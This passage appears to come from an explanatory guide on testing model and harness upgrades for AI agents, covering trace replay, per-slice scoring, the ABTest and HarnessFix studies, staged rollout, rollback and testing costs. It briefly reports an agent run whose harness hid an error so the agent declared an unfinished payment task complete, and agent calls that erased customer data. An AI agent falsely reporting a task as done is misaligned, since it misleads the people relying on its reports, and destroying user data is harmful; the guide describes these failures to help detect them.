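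Harnesses with similar success rates can also differ widely in token use. *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* (Vats and Golev, 2026) found that the same model's pass rates in different harnesses were at most 8 points apart, while the tokens used per solved task differed by a factor of up to 40. A developer should therefore also fill in the two-by-two table for tokens per solved task.

### Pinning and replay

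Before making any of these comparisons, the developer has to pin everything possible, including the model, the harness release, the prompt, the tool definitions, and settings such as effort. In March, the agent changed for Claude Code users who had never set an effort level, even though they kept the same model.

Replaying recorded traces is then the cheapest test of a new model. The developer gives it a request from a saved trace and, whenever it calls a tool, returns the saved result instead of running the tool. No customer's record changes, and both versions work from the same data. In the account example, a saved trace might contain these calls:

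```
get_account(account_id="4812")           -> the record, with the old name
update_account(account_id="4812", ...)   -> {"status": "ok"}
```

The replay breaks once the new model departs from the old model's sequence of calls. If the new model first searches for other customers called Harbour Foods, a sensible precaution, the replay has no result to return because the old model never made that search. A saved result can also be out of date. If the new model fetches the record again after the update to check it, the replay returns the saved record with the old name, and the model may treat the update as failed.

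Replays of long tasks often break because the new model makes a different call from the old one. If the two models make the same call 90% of the time at each step, only about 35% of ten-step traces will replay to the end (0.9^10). Counting the rest as failures would make almost any new model look bad. Leaving them out would show little change, because the remaining traces are those where the new model behaved like the old one.

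The developer can instead give the new model the saved history up to some point and check only its next call. This works at every step of every trace, but the old model made the choices in that history, so the developer never sees how the new model handles the results of its own choices. A more complete solution is a test copy of the accounts service that resets to the same state before each run. The new model can then make any sequence of calls, and the developer checks the final record.

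*AgentAssay* (2026) reduces each trace to a set of numbers, including the mix of tools, the number of steps and the cost, so testers can compare two versions even if they take different paths. A sudden change in these numbers is a good reason to read some traces, but it isn't necessarily a fault. Glean's agent, for example, made fewer calls after an upgrade that helped it. Some faults, such as a call that erases a billing address, can leave all these numbers unchanged.

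### Scoring the results

A total score can hide a serious loss in one kind of task, so the developer should also score each kind, or slice, separately. In this made-up example, the total barely moves:

| Task | Cases | Old version | New version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rename an account | 700 | 95% | 98% |
| Issue a refund | 200 | 90% | 91% |
| Merge two accounts | 100 | 80% | 60% |
| All | 1,000 | 92.5% | 92.8% |

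Checking many slices produces false alarms. With 20 independent slices and a 5% false-alarm rate for each, the chance of at least one false alarm is 64% (1 − 0.95^20). Choosing the slices before looking at the results helps, as does rerunning any suspicious slice on fresh cases.

Each case also needs several runs on both versions, since some negative flips happen by chance. Google's *The Anatomy of Harness Engineering* recommends tracking total pass rates over time, so that ordinary variation doesn't delay an upgrade. This is reasonable for small mistakes but not for rare and serious ones, such as deleting a customer's data. If a model does that in 1% of runs, a test of 300 runs still has a 5% chance of missing it (0.99^300).

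The traces from these runs contain every tool call the new model made, and a short program can easily check each one against its schema. The program should read the model's original output, before the harness repairs or drops anything, or it may miss invented keys like those from Opus 4.8. Where strict schemas already guarantee the form of a call, the developer has to check its effects. The call that erased Harbour Foods' billing address was valid, but a check that fields the user didn't mention had stayed the same would have caught the error.

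### Tests from old failures

Past failures are an obvious source of test cases, but a bug report is rarely usable as written. For example, a user may report that files disappeared during a move without listing the steps that led to it. A test that copies one report exactly also checks only that situation.

Dai, Openja and colleagues (2026), in *ABTest*, describe a way to turn such reports into more general tests. They collected 400 reports about Claude Code, Codex and Gemini CLI, including the one about Anuraag Gupta's lost files. From these they extracted 47 workflows, such as "attempt an operation, check the result, recover", and 128 actions, such as reorganising files in a folder. A language model reviewed the possible pairs of workflows and actions and kept 647 that made sense. They then turned each pair into a concrete task in a copy of a real software project.

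In one test, the agent had to run the project's tests, produce two report files, delete one and confirm that the other was still there. One agent deleted the right file, but then reran the tests, which recreated the file, and tried to edit an unrelated test file. A check of only the final answer could easily have missed these mistakes.

The researchers ran the 647 tests once on each of five combinations of model and harness. Automatic checks flagged 1,573 possible problems, and two of the researchers confirmed 642 of them (40.8%) by hand. Of the confirmed problems, 134 were critical and 368 minor. When they reran the critical cases, over 90% of the problems came back. The runs cost just over $2,100, or about $3.30 per confirmed problem, not counting the time spent rejecting 931 false alarms. Nobody knows how many problems the automatic checks missed.

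The results also suggest that a new model needs new tests. In Claude Code, Dai and colleagues confirmed 119 problems with Claude 4.5 Haiku and 87 with the older Claude 3.5 Haiku, but only 9 occurred with both. In Codex, they confirmed 166 with GPT-5.1-Codex-Mini and 95 with GPT-4o-mini, with 28 in common. Some of this mismatch is due to chance, because each test ran only once per model. The newer models' higher counts don't prove that they were worse, because the researchers left out runs that ended early, which may have been more common with weaker models. Still, a developer who tested the new model only for the old one's known failures would have missed most of its problems.

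### A small release and a way back

No set of tests covers everything users do, so the next step is to give the new version a small share of real traffic. The developer should assign whole conversations at random, so that no session changes models halfway and both versions get similar work.

Sending the new version only a small share of traffic limits the damage but slows detection. Suppose an agent handles 10,000 tasks a day and the new version raises the failure rate from 2% to 4%. By the same formula as before, detecting the increase requires about 1,140 tasks on each version. That takes more than 11 days at 1% of traffic and a little over two days at 5%. These figures hold only if someone notices the failures, so a person or program has to check a sample of finished tasks for silent ones. Some faults also take time to appear. For example, a trial of half-hour sessions would never have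 triggered Claude Code's caching bug.

A rollback has to restore more than the model. In the two-by-two example, a developer who has adopted both new parts and then restores only the old model gets 88% instead of the original 90%. The gap can be much wider if the new prompt depends on something the old model does badly. It is safer to store the model name, prompt, tool definitions and harness release together and restore them as a set. A rollback also doesn't undo changes the agent has already made to customers' records.

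### Automated repair of the harness

If testing shows that the harness is at fault, software can now do part of the repair. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Failed Trajectories to Reliable LLM Agents*, built HarnessFix, which uses language models to change the harness while leaving the agent's own model alone. It works in four stages:

1. It rewrites each failed trace as a series of steps and records where each piece of information came from, why the harness moved on to the next step, and which code or prompt was involved.
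2. It follows these links back from the failure to the steps responsible, then groups failures with the same cause, so that one accident doesn't lead to a change.
3. It chooses from a list of repair types, such as checking arguments or limiting retries, and writes a patch that may change only certain files.
4. It runs the patched harness on separate tasks, and accepts the patch only if the failure becomes rarer and few previously solved tasks are lost.

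In one case, an agent had to request a payment, but its call left out the email address that the documentation required. The harness hid the resulting error, recorded the step as a success and let the agent declare the task complete. The fix makes the error visible and blocks completion until there is evidence that the payment request exists.

The table gives the share of unseen test tasks that GPT-5 mini completed. Meta-Harness is an earlier system that rewrites harness code using past scores and traces.

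| Benchmark | Test tasks | Original harness | Meta-Harness | HarnessFix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GAIA | 60 | 43.3% | 56.7% | 61.7% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 100 | 45.3% | 54.7% | 57.3% |
| AppWorld | 90 | 36.7% | 40.4% | 43.0% |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 34 | 17.6% | 23.5% | 26.5% |

With four other models, HarnessFix improved on the original harness by 5.9 to 17.7 points. Improvement in every setting is good evidence that the repairs help. The lead over Meta-Harness is less certain because it is one to three tasks per benchmark. On GAIA, though, HarnessFix used 57.6 million tokens, compared with 94.2 million for Meta-Harness.

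HarnessFix's check for lost tasks is weak on Terminal-Bench, its smallest benchmark. It had 17 tasks for this check, and at a success rate of 17.6% the original harness would have solved about three of them. The check could therefore miss a patch that breaks many kinds of task.

Automatic repair can also fit a harness too closely to the tasks used to choose it. In *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution* (2026), automatically designed harnesses for competition mathematics lost more than 10% in accuracy on new problems. HarnessFix's figures account for this because they come from separate tasks, but those tasks belong to the same benchmarks, and a company's own work may differ more.

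A repair made for one model may also be unnecessary for the next. *HarnessX* (2026), which describes another system for improving harnesses automatically, reports gains of 44.0 points for the small Qwen3.5-9B and 11.2 points for Claude Sonnet 4.6 on a set of simulated household tasks. A developer who upgrades from a weak model to a strong one should therefore test the new model with and without the old repairs.

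### What testing costs, and when it has to end

The runs in ABTest cost about 65 cents each. A two-by-two test that runs 200 tasks five times in each of the four conditions would take 4,000 runs and cost about $2,600 at that price. ABTest used small models, and long tasks with a leading model could cost many times more. Reading the traces and maintaining a test copy of each tool may cost more than running the model.

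Few teams could afford a full test of every harness release when there are ten a week. Running a set of 50 tasks twice would cost about $65 and would have revealed the jumps in token use in Qwen Code, though not a 3-point loss of quality. The full test is best saved for new models and the riskiest harness changes. According to Ben Sghaier and colleagues, these are changes to the code that exchanges messages with the model and the code that decides what the model sees. Their evidence is modest correlations across 35 releases, but the Claude Code caching bug was in the second kind of code.

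Skipping an upgrade only postpones testing, because the provider eventually retires the pinned version. After that, developers can't switch back to the old model or run it in either harness, so they can no longer run half of the tests in the two-by-two table. With 60 days' notice, a developer has time to run the old model on the full set of tests and save its calls, results and final records. These can still serve as a baseline for the tasks in the set, but not for tasks added later. A team that hosts an open-weight model on its own servers can keep running the old version for as long as it wants.
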